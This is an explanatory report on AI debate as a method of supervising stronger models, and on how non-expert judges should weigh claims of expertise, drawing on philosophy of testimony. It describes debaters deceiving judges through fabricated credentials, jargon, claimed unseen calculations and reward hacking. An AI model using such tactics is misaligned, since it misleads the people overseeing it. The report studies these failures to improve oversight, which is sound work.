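# How non-expert judges should weigh claims of expertise in AI debate

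## What does a non-expert judge do in an AI debate?

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who knows less about the subject than they do, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI model standing in for one. The verdict can settle the question, but it is mainly intended for training the systems. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so over many debates both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins.

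A debater may win by giving reasoning that the judge can follow, or by seeming more knowledgeable. Debaters can claim a qualification, cite an authority or write with an expert's confidence, and a non-expert judge has to decide how much weight to give these signs of expertise.

### Why the judge knows less than the debaters

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works only while people can tell a good output from a bad one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, compare this kind of training to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

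The comparison now fits real systems. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that AI exceeds human performance in competition mathematics and coding, and that people giving feedback in such fields can no longer evaluate whether the outputs are correct. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a rater who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will run. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how to reward the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it themselves.

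Hiring better-qualified judges helps only up to a point, beyond which everyone is a non-expert. Irving and Askell (2019) observe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that one question may require more specialties than any one person has, and that a sufficiently advanced system may have deeper expertise than any human.

### The game and its premise

Both systems see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

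In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turn a judge's votes into training rewards. One model solves a mathematics problem as "Alice" and criticises the solution as "Bob". A weaker AI judge votes eight times, and if six of the votes go to Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Training then adjusts the model using both rewards. Human votes would cost far more, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict what human judges would decide and having it judge most debates. A human judge's habits, good or bad, would then shape the verdicts in many debates that no person reads.

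Irving and colleagues use an example from arithmetic to show how debate could get the truth out of systems that know more than the judge. The question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which no judge can count. Alice states a total, and must also state how many primes fall in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The judge can check that these two counts add up to the total. If they do and the total is false, at least one of the counts is false too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice must then split that half in the same way. After about thirty splits, the dispute has shrunk to whether one particular number is prime, and the judge can test that number to find out who lied.

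The general result is that, with perfect play, a judge capable only of fast computation (time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem) can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. If the same judge checks a single system's answer without an opponent to attack it, the judge can solve only problems in NP, the class whose problems have solutions that are quick to verify once someone supplies them. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since people are not algorithms and most questions do not divide into parts as neatly as a count of primes.

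For debates in ordinary language, the proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The reasoning is that a liar has to keep a whole story consistent with the facts, while an honest opponent only needs to show that one part is false. In one informal game, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can see only a single pixel. The honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar, defending "dog", says it is a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. Honest players usually won. Irving and Askell warn that such games may give honesty an advantage that would not carry over to machines, because human liars are slow to invent details.

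Irving and colleagues say that whether the premise holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and much of the uncertainty concerns the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists "good human input" among its assumptions, meaning that judges reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions they actually face. Irving and Askell suspect that debate corrects the errors of judges above some threshold and amplifies the errors of judges below it. They add that the judge needs something to check, since argument cannot help a judge decide how a coin landed if only the debaters saw it.

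### Variations that change the judge's position

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of RLHF, with an adviser who argues for the wrong answer exactly half the time. Their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, except that the chatbot usually hasn't been told to argue for a wrong answer.

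A debater's defense of an answer is evidence for it only if the debater chose which answer to defend. In the original proposal both debaters choose, and they may even give the same answer, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the positions instead, because they want to see whether an honest debater can beat a determined liar. If Alice was assigned an answer, a coin toss could have put Alice on the other side, where the same model would have argued just as firmly. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that their strongest model, when it chose its own answer, was right on 84% of the questions that involved no hidden text or images. A judge who trusted that model's choice would usually be right but would be misled on the remaining 16%, which are the cases that oversight exists to catch. *Debate Helps Weak Judges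 Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cautions that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak in comparisons with debate.

The 2026 mathematics experiment uses an arrangement in between, in which Bob has no rival answer to defend. One set of instructions even tells Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. But Bob's reward is still the share of the votes that Alice doesn't get, so a judge would be unwise to treat Bob as neutral.

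Judges can be "non-expert" in two different ways. Some lack information. Michael and colleagues asked questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Debaters could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the system marked as genuine. The judge gave a probability for each answer and could request another round for a small points penalty. Such a judge can understand everything in the debate, and the right quote may be enough to decide it.

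Other judges have all the facts but lack the skill to see what follows from them. Barnes and colleagues used physics puzzles, one of which asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also hid no text from their 507 human participants, who were not experts in the scientific and technological topics under debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Irving and colleagues admit that hiding information uses "knows more" as a stand-in for "thinks better". This is convenient, but it leaves out the situation in which claims of expertise have the most influence, where the judge has the evidence and needs somebody to explain it.

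### Four ways to claim expertise

In an invented example, a homeowner wants to know whether a balcony four metres wide and two metres deep will safely hold a hot tub. The judge has the builder's drawing, which sets a limit of 400 kilograms per square metre, and the tub's data sheet, which lists a base of two metres by two and a weight of 2,300 kilograms with water and bathers. Alice argues that the balcony will hold, and Bob argues that it won't.

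Alice begins by stating a credential, "I am a structural engineer with twenty years in practice." If a person said this, it could be true, and the judge could look for a licence or an employer. Alice is a language model, so the claim is false.

Next Alice says that the building code permits such loads and that most engineers would agree. Here she relies on the credibility of others by citing an authority and a consensus. The judge may be able to find the clause in the code, but it is harder to tell whether the clause covers this balcony.

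The next sentence is about ample flexural reserve at the root of the cantilever under the ultimate limit state. Some of that may be meaningful, but a lay reader is swayed by the expert manner, with its technical vocabulary, fluency and confidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, use the term pro-jargon bias for the tendency to take specialised language as a sign of credibility or rigour even when it adds no information or reasoning. An opponent like Bob will find this manner hard to rebut because it makes no claim that Bob could show to be false.

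Finally Alice says, "I have run the full calculation, and it passes." She is claiming to have done a check that the judge did not see, and Bob may not have seen it either. In the training set-up of Kenton and colleagues, each player reasons in a private section that neither the judge nor the other player sees.

Bob, of course, can make all four claims for the opposite answer.

### Testimony and argument

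All four rely on the judge believing something because of who is speaking. Philosophers call a statement accepted on that basis testimony. In this report, an argument gives the hearer something to check, and its strength doesn't depend on who makes it. Bob argues that 2,300 kilograms on four square metres is 575 kilograms per square metre, and the limit on the drawing is 400. The judge can do that division whether or not Bob is an engineer.

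Debate aims to end in arguments that judges can check for themselves. The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* hopes that every answer people rely on will trace back to a context in which a human fully understood why it is correct, with little deference to the model. In practice, judges usually have to check some claims and take others on trust. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof in category theory, a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Both debaters accept three premises about "free functors" and "left adjoints", and they disagree only on whether a fourth statement follows. A judge with basic mathematics can check that step without knowing what the terms mean. The judge still has to take the premises on trust, but this is safer because the opponent had every reason to attack them and didn't. Irving and colleagues wonder whether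 people are any good at judging arguments this way, and whether a debater could hide a flaw from both the judge and the opponent.

Testimony can still be good evidence, and the likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how good. It is the probability of seeing a sign if the speaker is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the speaker is wrong. Suppose a neighbour tells you, sounding certain, that the last bus has gone. If she sounds certain nine times in ten when she is right about buses and three times in ten when she is wrong, her certainty has a likelihood ratio of 3. If you had thought the chances were even, the odds that the bus has gone are now three to one. If she sounded certain equally often whether right or wrong, the ratio would be 1 and her certainty would not change the odds.

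In the balcony example, Alice replies to Bob's division that the tub, spread over all eight square metres of floor, comes to less than 290 kilograms per square metre, well inside the limit. The judge can check that sum too, and it is correct. The dispute is now about whether a limit per square metre may be averaged over empty floor. Bob may be able to bring this within the judge's reach, for instance by pointing out that the same averaging would allow an eighty-tonne tub on a balcony a hundred metres long. If he does, the founding premise works as its proposers hoped. But Alice can answer that slabs share load sideways, which is true to a degree, and that engineers have rules for how far, which is also true. Alice then says the rules favour the tub, Bob says they don't, and each claims to have checked. The judge has only their word, and no likelihood ratio to attach to either claim. Testing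 the claims would take knowledge of structural engineering, and the judge needed the debate because they lack that knowledge.

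## How can a novice choose between two rival experts?

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, philosophers asked how a layperson should choose between people who both claim to know. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) gave the question its modern form, the "novice/2-expert problem", in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which one to believe. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or isn't confident enough in those opinions to settle the dispute, and cannot train in the field before deciding.

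Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Goldman points out that this doesn't help a novice choose between rival experts, because the novice can't believe both. The novice needs evidence about the speakers. Jurors can find out whether each eyewitness was at the scene and how well each one sees, without having any view of their own about who committed the crime. Goldman lists five possible sources of evidence about experts: the arguments the two experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who certify experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

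Grundmann's *Experts* describes a German television debate that shows how hard this choice can be for novices. In 2018 German cities were considering bans on diesel cars because the European Union limits nitrogen oxide in the air to 40 micrograms per cubic metre. The German Society for Pneumology, relying on a meta-analysis of 400 papers, argued that even lower levels harm elderly and ill people. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, wrote a reply that 113 others co-signed, most of them medical doctors. In January 2019 Köhler met the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a talk show. Köhler was quick and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and kept citing numbers and studies. Both were professors, and according to the next day's press, the audience had no idea whom to believe.

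### What makes someone an expert

Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. A real expert has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people, enough to meet some absolute standard, and can work out true answers to new questions. Goldman also uses "expert" in a weaker sense for someone who knows all the evidence and published arguments but has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. A novice can find it very hard to spot such a person, who will recognise every study a rival mentions.

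Grundmann defines experts as people who have more evidence about a subject than most people and reason from it better, which makes them competent by an absolute standard as well as a relative one. He thinks it would be wrong to define them by how many true beliefs they have, and gives the example of Max, who knows no mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, who is a world-famous mathematician. Max can answer almost any mathematical question correctly by asking Andrew, but this doesn't make him a mathematician. Experts also don't need to understand why their answers are right. The Indian mathematician Ramanujan found correct results that he could not prove, and other people would have been wise to believe him.

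Max is as useful as Andrew to a novice who only wants the answer to one question. The difference between them matters when the novice counts how many people support each answer, because Max and Andrew together are only one source.

### Judging the arguments

Goldman distinguishes two kinds of statement that experts make in a debate. Esoteric statements belong to the field, and the novice cannot tell whether they are true, either because the vocabulary is unfamiliar or because the novice understands the claim but cannot check it. Exoteric statements are ones the novice can check. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the novice usually cannot judge how strongly they support the conclusion either.

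An argument can still give a novice a reason to believe its conclusion in two ways. In what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, the novice comes to see that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. This is ideal, but rare when experts are arguing. In indirect argumentative justification, the novice infers from how the two experts argue which of them knows more, and therefore which is more likely to be right. Suppose that one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other brings, and the other never offers one in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good. But the first expert's better command of the subject could explain the pattern, and Goldman thinks a novice may reasonably treat the pattern as inconclusive evidence that the first expert knows more.

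He puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, which well-coached witnesses can also give. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for a good one, as in adversarial courts.

Grundmann doubts that any of this has substantial weight. A novice can see how many objections somebody raises and how fast the answers come, but a quack may match or outdo a real expert on both counts. It would be more useful to know how many of the objections were good and how many of the answers were correct, but judging that largely takes the expertise a novice lacks. The nitrogen oxide debate supports him. Köhler argued that if the official limit made sense, regular smokers, who breathe in concentrations up to a million times higher, would die within months. Any viewer could follow that argument, but it was easy to miss that the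 pneumologists' warning concerned elderly and ill people, so the survival of smokers in general doesn't answer it. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing, though the overwhelming majority of researchers in the field agreed with Wichmann.

Grundmann goes further and says that laypeople shouldn't use their own reasoning to judge experts' claims at all, because they ought to defer to experts. This is less persuasive when two experts disagree. A duty to defer doesn't help the novice choose between them, and anyone can spot some errors, such as a sum that doesn't add up.

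Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a narrower test that avoids part of the difficulty. She asks whether a speaker keeps repeating a claim after someone has publicly answered it, without responding to the answer. She calls this dialogic irrationality. In her example, a critic of evolutionary theory says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the critic simply repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still tell that the critic has not responded to the palaeontologist's evidence.

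Anderson admits that the test is easy to pass. If the opponent had falsely said that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, the reply would still have had the form of a rational response, and it would have passed. So the test gives good evidence against a speaker who fails to respond, but hardly any in favour of one who does.

### Credentials

Goldman treats credentials, such as degrees and professional licences, as a form of agreement among experts, because established members of a field certify trainees who have mastered its methods and accept what it regards as basic facts. So a credential can't be worth more than the field that grants it. He mentions that Robyn Dawes, in a critique of the mental health professions, found their real expertise very doubtful despite their credentials.

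Anderson gives laypeople a scale of expertise with eight levels. At the bottom are people with no scientific training, followed by people with a science degree, scientists with doctorates in other fields, and scientists from other fields with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics. Above them are people with a doctorate in the field itself, then those who regularly publish research in it, those whose findings other researchers build on, and finally the field's leaders. She thinks the weight given to a person's word should rise especially steeply over the top three levels. Anyone with a web browser can usually find out a speaker's level.

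The ladder would have helped the German audience. Both guests were professors, so their titles didn't help viewers choose between them, but Grundmann notes that a glance at Wikipedia would have. Wichmann was doing research on the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides. Köhler directed a hospital and had written a textbook on lung medicine, but had never done research on nitrogen oxides.

Even a top ranking among experts is evidence about a person's past work, so it doesn't establish that their current claim is true. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, who made his name as a virologist and later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

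### Counting experts

A novice could side with the rival whom most other experts support, but Goldman argues that the weight of their support depends on how they formed their views. A guru may have a thousand disciples who believe whatever he believes. Goldman uses a short probability argument to show that their agreement is no reason to believe the guru.

Let H be the disputed claim, X(H) the fact that expert X believes it, and Y(H) the fact that expert Y believes it. The strength of X's opinion as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

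$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \text{not-}H)}$$

When Y agrees with X, the ratio for the two opinions together is

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)\times P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ H)}{P(X(H)\mid \text{not-}H)\times P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ \text{not-}H)}$$

If Y is a disciple who always agrees with X, Y's agreement is certain whether H is true or false. Both of the added terms equal 1, so the second ratio is the same as the first. The terms cancel whenever they are equal, for example if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

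A second expert's agreement can add evidence in two ways. The second expert may have reached the view separately, for example by running a different experiment, or may have started from the first expert's reasons, looked for overlooked flaws, and found none. Goldman thinks novices can often expect scientists to check one another like this, and that near-unanimity among them may then be good evidence. When the numbers are closer, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another. Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

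Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that followers can add evidence and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, set out the objection in detail. A follower who knows nothing about the subject may still know a good deal about whom to follow. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts a cold day, and several sensible people who know her past forecasts believe her. If they are good judges of forecasters, their trust is evidence that she is reliable, and so, indirectly, that the day will be cold, even if they are bad at forecasting themselves.

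An invented example shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of frost tonight, and a forecaster predicts it. You think she is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. Her prediction should raise your confidence in frost to 70%. Your neighbour, who can't forecast weather but has followed her results, then tells you that he believes her. If he believes good forecasters 80% of the time and guessers 20% of the time, your confidence should rise to 82%, even though he knows nothing about tonight's weather beyond what she said. If he believed every forecaster, your confidence should stay at 70%. And if you had already known that she is right 90% of the time, you would have been at 90% before he spoke, and his agreement wouldn't change that.

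The example is consistent with Goldman's algebra. In the case where the neighbour's opinion helps, he is more likely to agree with the forecaster when she is right than when she is wrong, because good forecasters are right more often and he tends to pick good ones. The example refutes only the inference from "he takes his opinion entirely from her" to "his opinion is no evidence". Coady defends going by the numbers with qualifications, and he agrees with Goldman that it is often a bad idea.

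In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes that agreement adds nothing when you could have predicted it with certainty. This rule fits both sides' examples, because the disciple was certain to agree with the guru and the choosy neighbour was not. It also applies to people who have never copied anybody. In one of Barnett's cases, one person judges the sex of a chick by its head movements, while millions of others judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the one person says female and the millions say male, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because once one of the millions had applied the method, the verdict of all the rest was certain.

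Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, compares ten identical experts who decide separately to one person who checks the same evidence ten times. Real experts are never that uniform, but many of them learned the same methods from the same teachers. Wright argues that a consensus is valuable when people with different skills and background knowledge have tried to find fault with a claim. These people may influence each other a great deal. One may explain to another why an alternative explanation fails, and together they may reach a true conclusion that neither could have reached alone. Wright also shows that no purely mathematical proof can establish that more independent groups are more reliable. A proof by Finnur Dellsén assumes that a more independent group and a less independent one are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. If both are instead equally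 likely to agree on it when it is false, the less independent group is more reliable.

All this makes Köhler's 113 co-signatories hard to assess, because we can't tell from the number of signatures why they signed. If each of them had examined the studies on nitrogen oxide and reached his conclusion, their agreement would be strong evidence for it. If they signed because the argument about smokers sounded right to them too, they had made the same inference as the television audience.

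### Interests and biases

According to Goldman, if a novice has good evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the second expert. Evidence of bias is often easier to find than any other kind. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

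Company-funded reports avoid an unfavourable conclusion 95% of the time, so one more that does so is little reason to think well of the drug, though an unfavourable one would be worth noticing. The figures don't establish which group was nearer the truth, since companies may prefer to fund studies of their better drugs.

Anderson adds other signs of dishonesty that laypeople can sometimes check, such as earlier plagiarism or faked data, quotations taken out of context, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Grundmann observes that finding these signs is a reason to distrust a speaker, but their absence doesn't show expertise, because many honest and impartial people know nothing about a given topic, such as nitrogen oxide.

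The test also requires one expert to have more to gain than the other, and often both have something to gain. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by an entire field, for example when researchers exaggerate their findings to outsiders because they all depend on the same funding. A novice who consults other experts in that field will hear the same exaggeration.

### Track records

Goldman thinks that past success may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's present answer may still be able to judge earlier ones, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who has no idea what is wrong with a car can still tell whether it runs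 once the mechanic has finished.

If an expert is repeatedly right, luck soon becomes a poor explanation, especially when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks one effective medicine out of tens of thousands probably didn't guess. People with proven expertise can also train others and identify who else is competent, so a novice may have some reason to trust an expert they trained or endorsed, even if nobody has checked that expert's own record.

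A novice can seldom get hold of an expert's track record. Jurors can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Grundmann adds that many fields, including history, philosophy and much of biology, make few predictions, and that scientists confirm many of their predictions in laboratories, with results that laypeople couldn't interpret. Viewers couldn't have worked out from their own observations whether Köhler or Wichmann had the better record on nitrogen oxide, because nobody can tell from seeing a particular death that traffic fumes caused it.

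### Trusting science first

Grundmann concludes that only one method works across most subjects. Laypeople should first take membership of the scientific community as a sign of basic competence, and then believe what the large majority of scientists in the field believe. The first step is necessary because agreement is only useful evidence among competent people, so novices need a way to identify them that doesn't rely on agreement. He argues that science can provide this when it admits only trained or talented people, is open to all positions, rewards critical thinking and encourages its members to compete. If laypeople learn that a field has stopped working like this, as genetics did in the Soviet Union under Lysenko, they should stop trusting it.

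Anderson also relies on consensus, and she tests whether ordinary people can find one. She assumes a reader with a high-school education who looks only at the first few results of a web search. In 2011, a search for "global warming" led to Wikipedia, and from there to a survey of published climate research. In that survey, 75% of the papers accepted or took for granted that human activity was warming the planet, 25% dealt with other matters, and none rejected the idea. She thinks this shows that Americans who doubted the consensus had the means to discover it. She blames their doubts on irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings are unwelcome. She advises laypeople to suspend judgment on questions where experts do not yet agree.

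### Does applying the tests take expertise?

A reader who follows Anderson's method has to trust Wikipedia, the survey it cites and the journals the survey covered. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, bases a general objection on this kind of dependence. He agrees that the usual criteria are the right ones and that people do use them, but he denies that novices who are truly unsure whom to trust can use them to find out.

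Levy goes through the criteria and considers what happens when the other side contests the result. Dissenters attribute the consensus on climate change to groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how much scientists should rely on one another. Scientists have to do this a lot, since a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and members of a large laboratory can't repeat each other's work. The right amount of deference varies by field, and it takes an insider to know it. If the novice brings up the dissenters' funding, they answer that climate scientists also depend on grants and care about prestige. Levy doesn't think the two pressures are equal, but he thinks a novice with real doubts would struggle to establish the difference.

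Both sides can also have credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported industry-backed campaigns of doubt, and opponents of Covid vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Track records have a similar weakness. If your new brake pads work, you know the mechanic can fit them, but not whether you needed them. On larger questions, experts disagree about what counts as success. Economists and epidemiologists disagreed about whether Covid lockdowns did more good than harm, which depends partly on how many people an economic slump kills. Researchers have not settled that even for the 2008 recession. One study attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to it, while other work finds that overall mortality tends to fall during recessions.

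Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their own field, and generally regard such judgments as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who decides which of two experts is more trustworthy does much the same thing with less training. If a physicist shouldn't judge a dispute in epidemiology, a bus driver shouldn't either. Judging the experts instead of their claims doesn't help if that also takes knowledge of their field.

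On his account, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts the universities trusts the professors they appoint. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the *New York Times* both respond to an expert's stated position and institution, and both behave reasonably given the sources they started with. People who end up with false beliefs usually trusted the wrong institutions to begin with rather than skipped a check, and using the criteria carefully would lead them to trust the wrong experts too. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, likewise argues that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts.

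Levy therefore recommends improving institutions instead of trying to improve novices. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, trade associations, stock exchanges and government regulation partly replaced reputation. He wants something comparable for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people, real experts are easier to find than charlatans, and widely trusted bodies endorse well-tested claims. He acknowledges that this could give dangerous power to whoever runs these institutions.

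The eclipse example provides the best reply to Levy. A person who watches the sky darken at the predicted minute can check the prediction without knowing any astronomy or extending trust from one institution to another. Levy answers that disputes so easy to settle don't last, and writes that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". But he thereby concedes that novices have used such tests successfully. His examples are the disputes that remain after easy tests have settled the others, so they make the tests look weaker than they are.

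The eclipse example also helps defend the first step of Grundmann's method. Grundmann assumes that laypeople know how science selects its members, and Levy could reply that they know this only from sources they already trust. But when predictions come true in public, and machines and medicines visibly work, laypeople have a reason to trust the institutions behind them that doesn't depend on what those institutions say about themselves. Goldman's point about training then gives laypeople a reason to extend some of that trust to experts whose work outsiders can't check.

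Levy also sets a high standard when he asks for criteria that separate people who trust well from people who trust badly. A sign can be useful even if it is only somewhat more common among those who are right. Levy grants that skilled imitators of expertise may not be able to name as many well-qualified supporters as the mainstream can. If so, the number of such supporters is still some evidence of who is right, even though both sides have some.

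This reply works best against cranks and in fields with visible results, and it gets weaker the further a question lies from anything the public can observe. Astronomers' success in predicting eclipses gives a novice little reason to believe a nutritionist about sugar. The reply also gets weaker when someone has studied the novice's tests and set out to pass them, because the novice then can't tell how reliable the tests still are. Where both sides have real credentials and dispute what would count as success, as they did over lockdowns, Levy's conclusion still holds. His own proposal partly shares the problem, because whoever designs the institutions has to know which experts are real. The designers would at least have time to keep records of who turned out to be right, unlike a novice watching two professors on a talk show.

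Anderson's advice to suspend judgment until the experts agree is sensible for a television viewer, but jurors can't follow it because they have to vote even when expert witnesses contradict each other.

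## Which signs of expertise mean anything when both experts are AI?

A judge in an AI debate has to vote too, because training requires a verdict. But most of Goldman's tests work by finding a difference between the two experts. Expert witnesses are different people with different careers, whereas two AI debaters are often the same model running twice. Carro and colleagues, for example, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides, and the two copies differed only in their instructions, which told one to defend a true statement and the other a false one.

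### The five tests applied to two copies

Arguments keep all their direct value, but their indirect value changes. When one human expert answers every point and the other doesn't, Goldman says a novice can infer that the more responsive one knows more. Copies of a model know the same things, so if one argues better, the likely causes are chance, speaking order and the position it had to defend. If true answers are generally easier to defend, the better performance is some evidence for the answer it defended. In this respect a debate between copies is fairer than the German television debate, where Köhler may have come across better because he was more skilled at television.

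Some positions are easier to argue than others for reasons unrelated to truth. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), AI models debated policy motions before AI judges. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although the motions were designed to be balanced.

Agreement is worth very little if it comes from more copies of the same system. Goldman called a guru's followers his "clones" figuratively, but here the term is literal. If Alice reports that twenty other systems agree with her, and all twenty are copies instructed to defend her answer, their agreement was certain whether or not she was right, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. Coady's defence of followers doesn't help, because it relies on followers being good at choosing whom to follow, and a copy doesn't choose. Agreement among copies that answer freely is slightly more informative.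 Language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs can differ, and twenty matching answers show that the model gives that answer reliably. The answer could still be wrong, since a mistake learned in training would appear in all twenty.

A person takes years to earn a licence and risks prosecution for inventing one, but a model can easily claim one on either side of any debate. Its opponent can point out that no language model is a chartered engineer, although that applies equally to both debaters.

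Telling a model that it is an expert doesn't make it one either. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) told language models to act as various kinds of expert. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short description of the expert, and to 66.3% with a long one. One model correctly calculated the probability that two dice total at least three when it had no persona. When told to act as a mathematician, it counted nine ways to roll less than three, though there is only one. Yet an AI judge gave higher scores to written answers on science and engineering when the model had expert instructions, partly because those answers were better structured. A newer model might not lose accuracy, but the instruction still adds no knowledge.

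The two debaters have equal and opposite interests, because any reward one gains, the other loses. Goldman advises trusting the less biased expert, but that doesn't help here, because the rules make both debaters equally biased. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what novices should do when all the experts may have biases or interests that don't align with the novices' own. Guerrero suspects that this is usually the case, and in an AI debate it certainly is. The judge can still use the debaters' interests to weigh particular statements. If Alice concedes that the drawing's limit applies to each square metre separately, the judge has more reason to believe it than if Bob had said it, because it hurts Alice's case.

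Goldman considers track records the best evidence of expertise, but they can't help a judge choose between two debaters that are copies of the same model. If the model is right 95% of the time, Alice and Bob can both truthfully claim that record, even though one of them is wrong in this debate.

The record also covers answers that the model chose for itself, not ones it was assigned. Goldman's example about testimony in general applies well to assigned answers. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. A judge similarly loses a reason to believe Alice's answer on learning that a coin toss decided which answer she would defend.

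### A worked example from even odds

The odds that Bob is right, after the judge sees some sign, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the sign's likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{Bob right}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{Alice right}\mid\text{sign})}=\frac{P(\text{Bob right})}{P(\text{Alice right})}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{Bob right})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{Alice right})}$$

Suppose the judge of the balcony debate starts at 50%, and Bob opens by claiming to be a chartered engineer. Suppose also that debaters in debates like this one claim a qualification 60% of the time, whether they are defending the right answer or the wrong one. The ratio of the two rates is 0.6 divided by 0.6, which is 1, so the judge should stay at 50%.

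Bob then points to a note on the builder's drawing, which says that the 400-kilogram limit applies to each square metre separately. The judge looks at the drawing and finds the note. Suppose debaters with the right answer produce a passage this good in 40% of debates, and debaters with the wrong answer do so in 10%, since a genuine passage sometimes favours the wrong side. The ratio is now 4 and the odds are four to one, so the judge should be 80% confident in Bob before hearing Alice's reply. If Bob mentions the engineering qualification again, that figure should not change.

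A second piece of evidence of the same quality would raise the odds to sixteen to one, or about 94%, but only if it was independent of the note. Another sentence in the same drawing that repeats the limit would add almost nothing. If Alice instead produces an equally good passage for her side, the judge returns to 50%.

Judges in a real debate don't have these percentages, but they can still ask whether a debater with the wrong answer would have been just as likely to do what this one did. A debater with the wrong answer is plainly just as likely to claim a qualification as one with the right answer.

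### Why rewarded signs lose their value

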